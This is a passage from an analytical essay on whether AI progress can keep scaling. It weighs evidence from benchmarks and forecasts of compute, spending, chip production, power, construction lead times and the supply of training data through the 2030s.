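FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned, has the opposite weakness. The technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. Scores rose to that level from about 5 percent in 14 months. With almost no room left for higher scores, nobody can now use the benchmark to tell whether models are still improving.

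### Compute or better methods?

None of these trends shows how much of the progress came from compute. Suppose a model's score is

S = a·log C + b·t,

where a is the gain from compute and b is the gain per year from better methods. If compute grows by a steady factor g each year, then log C also rises in a straight line, and the score goes up by a·log g + b a year. The trend reveals only that sum. A world where compute does nearly all the work and a world where better methods do would produce the same graph.

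The jump in capabilities that came with reasoning models is also weak evidence on whether more compute still improves models, because several things changed at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four capability measures rose two to three times as fast for reasoning models as for earlier ones. Over the same few months, developers increased their use of reinforcement learning, used more inference compute and had their models write out their reasoning. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though it had little data from before reasoning models. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on.

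Models built with the same method but different amounts of compute show the effect of compute more clearly. In July 2024 Meta released three versions of Llama 3.1, trained on roughly the same amount of text. The version with 8 billion parameters scores 115 on the ECI, the 70 billion version 125, and the 405 billion version 129. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters took about nine times the compute and added 10 points, while going from 70 to 405 billion took about six times and added 3.5. If training compute grows fivefold a year, gains at these rates would be between about 3 and 7.5 points a year. The actual trend for non-reasoning models was 6 points a year, so compute alone could explain anywhere from half of it to all of it. The scores have wide margins of error, and Meta used its largest model to improve the smaller ones, which makes the benefit of scale look smaller than it was.

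The newest evidence of acceleration has the same problem. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Rodriguez reports that METR did not find extra compute to be the cause and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot easily decide between these explanations, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from the published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The effects of compute and methods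 are also becoming harder to separate, since AI that does research needs chips both to run and to conduct its experiments.

### The sceptics' case in 2026

Few prominent sceptics now argue that models have stopped improving. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep rising quickly, a marked change from the tone of *AI Scaling Myths*. But they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with checkable answers, where AI has improved rapidly, and open-ended ones. There is good reason to expect such a gap, since reinforcement learning and inference compute both work best when a program can check the answer.

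The direct evidence comes from small but realistic tests. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all of the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected their work. In METR's November update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two with the highest ECI scores. Two research questions and one employer are a narrow basis for general conclusions, but the models fell short in every test.

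*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes the boldest version of the argument. It uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their internal work to calculate that their models succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Part of the gap arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. Even after a tenfold correction, the benchmark estimates are still three or four times as long.

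The main reply is that public results lag behind the companies' internal models. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* concedes that someone who looks only at released models could reasonably conclude that progress jumped once and then returned to its old pace. When Anthropic's unreleased models are included, progress on its capability index is about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks progress is slowing, but a weaker one to Kapoor and colleagues, because METR's estimate of the speed-up covers mainly tasks that are easy to measure.

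If task lengths double every four months, a constant 33-fold shortfall is a delay of only about 20 months. But the sceptical essay also reports that the length of task OpenAI's models could handle in real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. Four months of data from one company are not enough to show whether this slower growth will continue, but if it does, the benchmarks will increasingly overstate how much extra compute helps with ordinary work.

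## Can the compute used for frontier AI keep growing through the 2030s?

Compute for frontier AI can probably keep growing three- or fourfold a year until about the end of the 2020s, but not for much of the 2030s. Most of the growth comes from developers spending more, and spending can't keep growing much faster than the world economy for another decade. Once spending levels off, compute will grow mainly because chips get cheaper, which has recently added 40 to 50 percent a year. The main exception would be if AI made the economy itself grow much faster.

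### How fast compute is growing

Epoch AI's growth rates run from 2.5-fold to fivefold a year, depending on what one counts.

| What is growing | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | Since 2024 |
| Total capacity of AI chips | 3.3× | Since 2022 |
| Capacity of the largest single data centre | 3.3× | Since August 2024 |
| Compute in frontier training runs | 5× | Since 2020 |
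| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | Estimate of November 2026 |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | Estimate of November 2026 |

Chip sales are the best guide to what the industry can supply. Epoch AI estimates that they grew about sixfold in 2023, when buyers rushed for Nvidia's new H100 chip after the success of ChatGPT, and have grown 2.5-fold a year since. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant and may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. The total stock has grown faster, by 3.3-fold a year in Epoch AI's estimate, partly because of the 2023 surge. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will eventually slow to that rate.

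The leading developers' compute is growing faster than the industry's. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold a year, from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A developer's compute usually grows faster than its spending because each generation of chips provides more computing per dollar. But shortages can offset some of that gain, and by May 2026 the price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30 percent that year.

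Training runs don't grow in step with developers' chip fleets, because developers also use their chips to serve customers and run experiments. The AI news outlet Transformer reports in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that developers use a lot of compute to test training methods before they commit to a long run. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI, but runs may stop getting longer after 2027, because a run that takes too long finishes with outdated methods. Losing that third, measured on a logarithmic scale, would reduce fivefold growth to about threefold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

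### The 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. Its answer was that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by then. That is 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, about the same jump as from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Epoch AI estimated how large a run each of several limits would allow:

| Limit | Largest feasible run by 2030, in FLOP |
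|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power at sites across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is a limit because the steps of a training run must happen one after another, and each takes a minimum time however many chips share the work. Of the five limits, it leaves the most room for growth. Epoch AI expected power to limit growth first, followed by chip production.

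Two years on, training compute is growing roughly as forecast. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A comment under *My picture of the present in AI* estimates about 10²⁷ for Mythos and Spud, two of the largest models of 2026, assuming that 300 megawatts of chips ran for three months at 40 percent of their peak speed. Fourfold yearly growth from Llama 3.1, which took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, would have reached only about 6 × 10²⁶ by mid-2026. If the comment's estimate is right, compute would need to grow a little over threefold a year to reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, which is slower than the past trend.

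The hardware also seems to be arriving in time. Epoch AI's 2024 report assumed that 100 million H100-equivalents (units of capacity equal to one H100 chip) could complete a run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ needs about 22 million. If a developer can devote a fifth of its fleet to one run, in line with the comment's assumptions about Mythos and Spud, it needs 110 million in total, 65 times what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI would reach that total around the end of 2028 if its fleet kept growing fourfold a year, and by mid-2030 if growth slowed to 2.5-fold.

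A single data center project provides another check on the 2030 forecast. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be able to do over 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. Over nine months, that is about 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or twice as much with 8-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic. A developer is unlikely to use an entire site for that long, but with 8-bit arithmetic, one site could come within a factor of about 2.5 of the 2030 forecast three years early.

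A later Epoch AI report, *What will AI look like in 2030?*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gives a somewhat lower figure. It extrapolates current trends to training runs of about 10²⁹ FLOP on clusters of chips costing over $100 billion. Both reports concern what developers could do, and whether they will do it depends on someone being willing to pay.

### Money

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 6 gigawatts (GW) of power. A typical 1 GW AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The run would therefore need facilities costing about $230 billion, though the developer could use them for other work before and afterwards.

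The industry already spends several times that each year. Capital expenditure (capex) by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, expected it to rise another 75 percent in 2026 (*The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*). That would bring it to about $700 billion, which is also the figure in Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of this money pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep rather than new compute.

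However, those companies are running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that in the third quarter, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations, according to *AI data centers*. After that, they could increase that spending only by borrowing, selling shares or drawing down savings.

So far lenders have been willing to finance the growth of frontier compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue. About $15 billion pays for data centres at five sites. The other $34.5 billion buys Google's AI chips (TPUs) through a separate company that leases them to Anthropic and repays its lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which helps supply the chips, guarantees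 $30 billion of that debt. Most of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while the unguaranteed $4.5 billion pays 8.5 percent, partly because those lenders are also last in line for repayment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to limit frontier compute in the near term.

That seems right for the next year or two. These lending terms are weaker evidence about the 2030s, because lenders agreed to them during a boom and mostly with a supplier's guarantee. A fall in demand for AI would hurt Anthropic, the value of the chips and the supplier's business all at once.

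Revenue matters more in the long run, and it has grown very fast. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, report that OpenAI's annualised revenue tripled in a year to more than $40 billion, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together reached about $105 billion by August 2026. OpenAI expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, and Anthropic is spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, so their combined revenue now slightly exceeds their combined compute bill. This makes current spending look much less speculative than it did in 2024, though it doesn't guarantee that customers will pay ten times as much.

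Some forecasts already include a slowdown. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026*, published in November, forecasts another $4 trillion of investment in data centres and related equipment by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Spread evenly over 2026 to 2030, that is $800 billion a year, less than the nearly $1 trillion a year that Josh You expects AI capex to reach during 2026. The two figures cover somewhat different things, but the IEA's leaves almost no room for further growth of 70 percent a year. OpenAI's 2025 projections for its finances up to 2030 also showed much slower growth than its past trend, according to *Trends in economic inputs to AI*.

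### Chip factories

Money can buy only the chips that factories are able to make. One can see how much depends on them by dividing growth in training compute into physical parts, as a commenter does under Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025):

growth in training compute = gain in performance per unit of chip area × growth in chip area made for AI × growth in the share of it that one run uses.

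For the following three years, the commenter estimated growth of about 3.3-fold a year (1.35 × 1.65 × 1.5). Two of these factors have ceilings, because one training run cannot use more than all the AI chips in the world, and AI cannot take more than all the output of the most advanced chip factories.

The commenter estimated that AI used only 5 to 10 percent of the leading-edge output of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. AI could therefore grow by taking capacity from phones and other products. If its use grew 1.65-fold a year, AI would need all of that output after about five or six years, around 2030 or 2031, and further growth would then depend on new factories. Another commenter expected factory capacity to become a problem sooner, around 2028.

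Other parts of the supply chain already face shortages. The IEA lists memory chips, power equipment and advanced packaging, the process that joins processors and memory into one unit, and expects the shortages to last several years. The pressure on memory is reflected in its share of AI chip component costs, which rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent by May 2026, according to Epoch AI. In 2024, Epoch AI also forecast that packaging and memory would limit production, but concluded that manufacturers' plans would still allow a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

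That conclusion looks safe. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and at 2.5-fold growth a year the total would pass 600 million by late 2029. Even if growth slowed to twofold a year, the total would reach 640 million by the end of 2030, of which the forecast run would need only a small fraction, 22 million. Chip factories are a much more serious limit on exponential growth after 2030 than on the 2030 forecast.

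### Power

The IEA expects electricity use by the world's data centres to double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, and expects sites built for AI to account for about three-quarters of the increase. It tracks 93 large AI sites, whose capacity grew tenfold in two years to 17 GW in September 2026 and should reach about 50 GW once builders finish them. But planned data centres in Northern Virginia, Texas, Denmark and Finland would need far more electricity than local grids can currently supply, and the IEA says companies will not build all of them.

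These figures imply a slowdown for the industry as a whole. Data centres of all kinds have 120 GW of capacity, and the IEA expects another 120 GW by the end of the decade, three-quarters of it (about 90 GW) for AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. Epoch AI puts AI's current use at "tens of gigawatts". If that means 30 GW, AI's power supply would grow fourfold in four years, or 1.4-fold a year. The amount of calculation chips do per watt has been growing about 1.3-fold a year. At that pace, total AI compute would grow about 1.8-fold a year, or between 1.7-fold and 2.0-fold if current use is anywhere from 20 to 40 GW. All of these rates are well below the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales, so either chip sales will slow or the IEA's outlook is too low.

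It could be too low, because developers can get power without relying on the grid. Epoch AI points to solar panels with batteries and to on-site gas turbines, and thinks power is unlikely to hold back training before 2028. Many developers are trying gas, but satellite tracking in IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* shows that many of these projects are at an early stage, and AI data centres' sudden swings in demand make it hard for on-site plants to supply them reliably. The same page reports that conditional agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, most of which can help only in the 2030s.

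Powering a single training run is easier than powering the whole AI industry. A 6 GW run would use less than a tenth of the 90 GW that AI would gain by the IEA's figures. A developer can also split a run between sites in different regions, and Epoch AI expects the connections between them to be fast enough. A shortage of power can therefore slow the industry's growth considerably without preventing the largest training runs of 2030.

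### Construction time

Even with money, chips and power available, larger projects take longer. In an essay from 2025, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using it, at different levels of investment:

| Investment in compute | What it involves | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
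| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

Building a new chip factory takes ten thousand times as much investment as renting chips, and the lead time is four to five years longer. The rule of about one extra year for each tenfold increase in investment comes from this comparison.

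Longer lead times slow growth only if investors expand in stages, and Epoch AI argues that they will, because nobody knows what the returns will be. In early 2024, investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman sought $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. Investors are more likely to pay for one tenfold expansion and see what it earns before deciding on another, so they would have to wait out the lead time at each stage.

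If lead times grow with each expansion, the delays accumulate. Suppose a tenfold expansion would normally take a developer three years, but each one adds a further year to the lead time. The next expansion would take four years and the one after that five, so a hundredfold increase would take nine years instead of six. Epoch AI estimates a larger delay. OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing 2.2-fold a year, which would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI expected longer lead times to push that back to about 2035, which implies that the value of the compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year.

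The size of the effect is uncertain. Near the end of the essay, Epoch AI uses eight months for each tenfold increase instead of a year, and says that four months is plausible. Builders can also finish faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its Colossus data centre in 122 days. A project of that size typically takes up to two years. Builders can also work on several sites at once, as Anthropic's partners are doing at the five sites they financed with debt.

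Events since 2025 give the argument mixed support. Spending is growing faster, with OpenAI's now increasing threefold a year instead of 2.2-fold. But Cottier (2026), in *The record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled*, found that the record had doubled every seven months since August 2024 and expected no site much larger than Colossus 2, xAI's second data centre, until the second half of 2027. Such a pause would be expected if very large sites take longer to build. It won't necessarily slow developers down, since they can rent more sites.

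### When the leading developers run out of room

Part of the recent growth in frontier compute comes from the leading developers taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. That share can keep growing only until they have most of the chips. Josh You estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers used less than half. The rest ran smaller developers' models and social media recommendation systems, among other things.

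How long that takes depends on the two growth rates. If developers with a share s of world compute grow by a factor g a year and the world total grows by w, then after t years their share is

s × (g/w)^t.

Josh You's projection starts with the two leaders holding 20 percent of the world's AI compute. If their compute grows fourfold a year and the world total grows threefold, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent within five. If the world total instead grows 2.5-fold a year, as recent chip sales have, their share reaches 80 percent in three years, around the end of 2028.

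After that, the leaders' compute can grow fourfold a year only if the whole industry's does. The computing power a dollar buys has lately grown by 49 percent a year, so spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. Starting from Josh You's rough figure of $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about $7 trillion in 2029 and $20 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of what the world economy produces today.

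Even the industry's current pace can't last. Spending by the largest technology companies has been growing about 70 percent a year, and 1.7 × 1.49 is 2.5, which matches the growth in chip sales. If spending kept growing at that rate from 2027, it would reach $5 trillion in 2030, $14 trillion in 2032 and $70 trillion in 2035. Spending $5 trillion would be painful but conceivable if AI revenue kept rising, but $70 trillion is more than half of today's world output.

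Josh You doesn't predict that compute growth will stop suddenly. Flat spending would still add new chips each year to the ones already running. Suppose the amount of compute sold each year has been growing 2.5-fold annually when spending freezes, and a dollar then buys 1.4 times as much compute as it did the year before. If no chips wear out, the total stock of compute grows 1.8-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third, and its annual growth gradually approaches 1.4-fold. Developers could also move chips from other work into training. Growth in the compute used for training runs could therefore slow several years after growth in spending does.

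The estimates of each developer's share are rough, since companies rarely disclose what chips they use. But an error would shift the date only slightly. If the two leaders had 10 percent of world compute at the end of 2025 instead of 20, and their compute grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, they would still reach 80 percent by about the middle of 2030.

### When spending stops rising

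Nesov considers a single training system, the group of chips that trains one model. The system that trained GPT-4 in 2022 had about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips. The leading systems of 2024 had about 100,000 H100s, and Nesov expected one in Abilene, Texas, to have 400,000 to 500,000 of the newer Blackwell chips in 2026. Computing power would then grow about 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

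The cost of these systems rises too, from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $22–28 billion in 2026, or about 2.35-fold a year. At that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which probably couldn't happen without much more capable AI. The 2028 system would have about 2,000 times the computing power of the one that trained GPT-4. Nesov then assumes that developers stop increasing their budgets. Growth falls to the improvement in price-performance, about 1.4-fold a year, and the time for another 2,000-fold increase is

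ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 ≈ 22 years.

Compute growth that took six years would take until about 2050. Nesov expects training text to run short around the same time, which would worsen the slowdown.

The arithmetic is sound, so the argument depends on when budgets stop growing and how fast chips improve afterwards. Nesov now looks a little pessimistic about budgets. At current building costs, $140 billion would buy a system of under 4 GW, while OpenAI internally forecasts more than 10 GW of total capacity in 2027. If OpenAI comes close to that, it will easily be able to build a system of the size Nesov imagined for 2028. A single system costing $770 billion, which would be about 20 GW, is still far beyond any developer's current means.

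### Ways to soften the slowdown

Chips could become cheaper if Nvidia earned less on each one. A reply to Nesov suggests that competition could remove most of Nvidia's profit margin and cut the cost of a data centre by 30 to 60 percent. Google already avoids that margin by designing its own chips. In Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v6e provided two and a half times as much performance per dollar in 2025 as Nvidia's GB300. This overstates Google's advantage, because it compares Google's cost of obtaining a chip with Nvidia's selling price. More importantly, eliminating the margin would be a one-time saving. Nesov calculates that even a saving of about 60 percent would shorten the 22-year wait by 2.8 years.

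Rising chip output could help for longer. The commenter who divided compute growth into physical parts expects that in the long run the area of AI chips produced will grow 1.3-fold a year and performance per unit of area 1.2-fold. Together these would increase compute 1.56-fold a year, so another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years. Nesov replies that more output doesn't help a developer with a fixed budget unless it also makes each chip cheaper, and that chips are getting harder to make. His objection is strong, because if factories sell 30 percent more chip area every year at the same price per unit of area, their customers must spend 30 percent more every year.

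Of the reasons to expect a later slowdown, AI revenue has the most support from events so far. Nesov expected funding to stop rising around 2029 unless AI became a transformative commercial success, and revenue of over $100 billion a year at two companies suggests that it might. High revenue would justify larger budgets and postpone the slowdown, but it would not keep budgets doubling every year through the 2030s, because how much customers can pay also depends on the size of the economy.

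Only much faster economic growth could remove that last limit. Suppose AI spending stays at a fixed share of world output and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. If the economy grew 10 percent a year, compute would grow 1.5-fold. If it grew 30 percent a year, doubling in under three years, compute would grow 1.8-fold, still less than half the leading developers' recent rate. To sustain fourfold growth in compute, the economy would have to nearly triple every year. AI could also speed up the building of factories and power plants, through better project design or robots, but Epoch AI calls this "necessarily very speculative". AI-driven economic growth could therefore make compute grow much faster in the 2030s than Nesov expects, but still more slowly than it does today.

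### Chips after 2030

Once budgets level off, growth in compute depends mainly on how much more compute a dollar buys each year. Epoch AI found that this amount grew 49 percent a year for chips sold from 2023 to 2025, with a likely range of 36 to 66 percent. Another 2,000-fold increase in compute would take about 25 years at the low end of that range and 15 at the high end.

Three years is a short period, especially since the improvement was uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. But a longer comparison gives much the same average. After inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has about 200 times the performance, so its performance per dollar is about 37 times as high. Over nine years, that is also close to 50 percent a year.

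Epoch AI's measure excludes the speed gained by computing at lower precision. It multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, so doing twice as many operations at half the precision leaves it unchanged. Developers who moved from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic gained that doubling in addition to the improvement Epoch measures. They can halve precision only a few times before the numbers become too imprecise to use.

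It is harder to say whether chips will keep improving at the same pace. The commenter's long-run estimate is that performance per unit of area will grow 1.2-fold a year, well below the 1.35-fold assumed for the next few years, which is a further reason for caution. Moore's law, the decades-long tendency of chips to hold more and more transistors, may be of little help in predicting the pace. Nesov suspects that much of it consists of gains that look like one-offs, and that different people know about different ones at different times. If so, a forecaster who sees one gain running out may not know about the next. But newer chips may be more useful than their raw number of operations suggests. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra capacity to run agents should also help reinforcement learning, because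 the model generates a great many attempts during training.

The possible rates of compute growth lead to very different results over a decade. The table uses the scaling formula with an exponent of 0.155 and assumes enough data and no improvement in algorithms.

| Growth in compute per year | What could produce it | Years for a 90-fold increase | Increase over ten years | Reducible loss removed in ten years |
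|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5× | Recent growth in frontier training continues | 3 | 3.4 million-fold | 90% |
| 2.5× | Recent growth in chip sales continues | 5 | 9,500-fold | 76% |
| 1.8× | The economy grows 30% a year | 8 | 360-fold | 60% |
| 1.56× | Chip output and performance both keep rising | 10 | 85-fold | 50% |
| 1.4× | Budgets stay flat and chips get cheaper | 13 | 29-fold | 41% |
| 1.2× | Budgets stay flat and chips improve slowly | 25 | 6-fold | 25% |

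Compute could not grow as fast as in the top row throughout the 2030s without an economic transformation, and almost certainly could not grow as fast as in the second row either. The 1.4-fold and 1.56-fold rows are the most plausible for a decade of ordinary economic growth, though compute could grow faster in the first few years while budgets are still rising.

Slower growth in compute would also take time to affect the models. Developers need time to learn to use much larger systems well, and they can keep finding better ways to use the chips they have. One reply to Nesov estimates that if growth in compute slows greatly by 2029, progress in AI will not be obviously slower until 2031 or 2032.

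## Will there be enough training data?

Developers will probably run short of fresh human-written text before 2030, and those who train very sparse models may already be close. Training compute could still grow, because developers can repeat text, have a model rewrite it, or train on tasks instead. These substitutes work, but most of the published gains were measured on very small models, and some of the best substitutes belong to a few companies.

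### Why more compute calls for more text

Hoffmann and colleagues' advice to grow model size and data together gave Chinchilla 20 tokens per parameter. If a developer keeps that ratio at some value r, the rule C ≈ 6·N·D gives

D ≈ √(r·C/6).

A hundredfold increase in compute therefore requires ten times as much training text, so if compute grows fourfold each year, the amount of training text must double each year. Web text grows only about 3 percent a year, according to figures cited in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025).

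A developer can put extra compute into a larger model instead, but the gain soon runs out. With the exponents that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated, limited data causes about 54 percent of the reducible loss when the developer splits compute well between model size and data. Even an infinitely large model would remove only the other 46 percent. An 88-fold increase in compute would remove more than that if the data grew too.

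Mild shortages do little harm, however. By the same formula, a developer who has a third of the ideal text and trains a model three times larger gets about 6 percent more reducible loss, which is equivalent to losing 30 percent of the compute. Having only a tenth of the ideal text is equivalent to losing more than three-quarters of the compute.

Many recent models need more text than Chinchilla's ratio implies. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The compute per token then depends on the active parameters, which are the ones that token uses. A model is sparser if it uses a smaller share of its experts for each token. Abnar, Shah and colleagues found in *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) that sparser models reach a lower loss for the same compute, and that the best ones have more parameters in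 total but fewer active ones. Each token therefore takes less compute, so the same compute budget covers more tokens. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at all five compute budgets tested.

### Nesov's estimate

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov reads one of the graphs by Abnar and colleagues as showing that a model using one expert in eight does best with about three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary "dense" model, and a model using one in 32 with about six times as many. Meta found that 40 tokens per parameter was best for its largest Llama 3 model, so Nesov multiplies 40 by six to get 240 tokens per active parameter for a model using one expert in 32. The table applies the formula above to Chinchilla's ratio and to Nesov's.

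| Training run | Compute, in FLOP | Text wanted at 20 tokens per active parameter | Text wanted at 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest models of 2026 (rough estimate) | 10²⁷ | 58 trillion tokens | 200 trillion |
| Run on Nesov's 2026 system | 4 × 10²⁷ | 115 trillion | 400 trillion |
| Run on Nesov's 2028 system | 5 × 10²⁸ | 410 trillion | 1,400 trillion |
| Epoch AI's forecast for 2030 | 2 × 10²⁹ | 820 trillion | 2,800 trillion |

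The 1,400 trillion tokens that Nesov calculates for 2028 are far more than developers have disclosed using. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both released in 2025, used 36 trillion and 40 trillion tokens, so Nesov's figure is 35 times the larger dataset. It is also almost six times the size of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that most open datasets draw on, which held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023 with no filtering for quality.

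The ratio of 240 tokens per parameter is uncertain. Abnar and colleagues tested compute budgets only up to one fifty-millionth of the 2028 run's, and nobody has shown that Meta's ratio can simply be multiplied by the effect of sparsity. Developers can also choose a less sparse model. With one in eight experts active, the 2028 run would ideally use about 1,000 trillion tokens. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) found that denser models keep their reasoning ability better when data are limited, so a developer short of text might well choose one. The 1,400 trillion figure is best read as what an ideal run would use if text were unlimited.

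### How much text exists

The standard estimate comes from *Will we run out of data?* by Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), later updated with figures for 2024. They put Google's index at about 250 billion web pages, with around 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and four bytes per token. Allowing for uncertainty in each number, they estimate that the index holds a median of 510 trillion tokens, with a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

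Much of that is junk. They assume a developer can use 10 to 40 percent of it without making the model worse, and that training on this portion repeatedly is equivalent to having three to five times as much data. The midpoints of these ranges give roughly 100 trillion usable tokens, equivalent to about 400 trillion with repetition. They expect a single training run to use all of it between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028, at about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

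This matches the 410 trillion tokens in the table, because Villalobos and colleagues assume 20 tokens per parameter. At Nesov's ratio, a run of only 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use up the same stock. If compute grows fourfold a year, the stock would run out nearly two years earlier, in 2026 or 2027. The main disagreement is therefore about how much text is needed to train a model, and much less about how much exists.

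The share of usable text could also be lower. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) mentions a strict filter that keeps 2.4 percent of a raw pool of 280 trillion tokens, or under 7 trillion. But in the paper's experiments, training on one pass through unfiltered text worked better than training on 32 passes through strictly filtered text, so a developer who is short of text can relax the filter.

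Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* reports that training datasets have grown 2.7-fold a year. It projects that public human-written text could run out before 2030, but that data in general will not if either synthetic data or images, video and audio prove useful enough.

### Reading the same text again

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to find out what repeated text is worth. A model that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5 percent higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the results in a formula:

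D′ = U·(1 + 15·(1 − e^(−R/15))).

Training on the same text five times is worth as much as training once on 4.5 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times as much. No number of passes is worth more than 16 times as much.

Nesov suggests that 100 trillion tokens repeated 14 times might work for the 2028 run, though "probably not that well". By this formula, they would be equivalent to 970 trillion fresh tokens, about 30 percent less than the run needs. Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion training tokens would be equivalent to at most 640 trillion fresh tokens, however often they were repeated.

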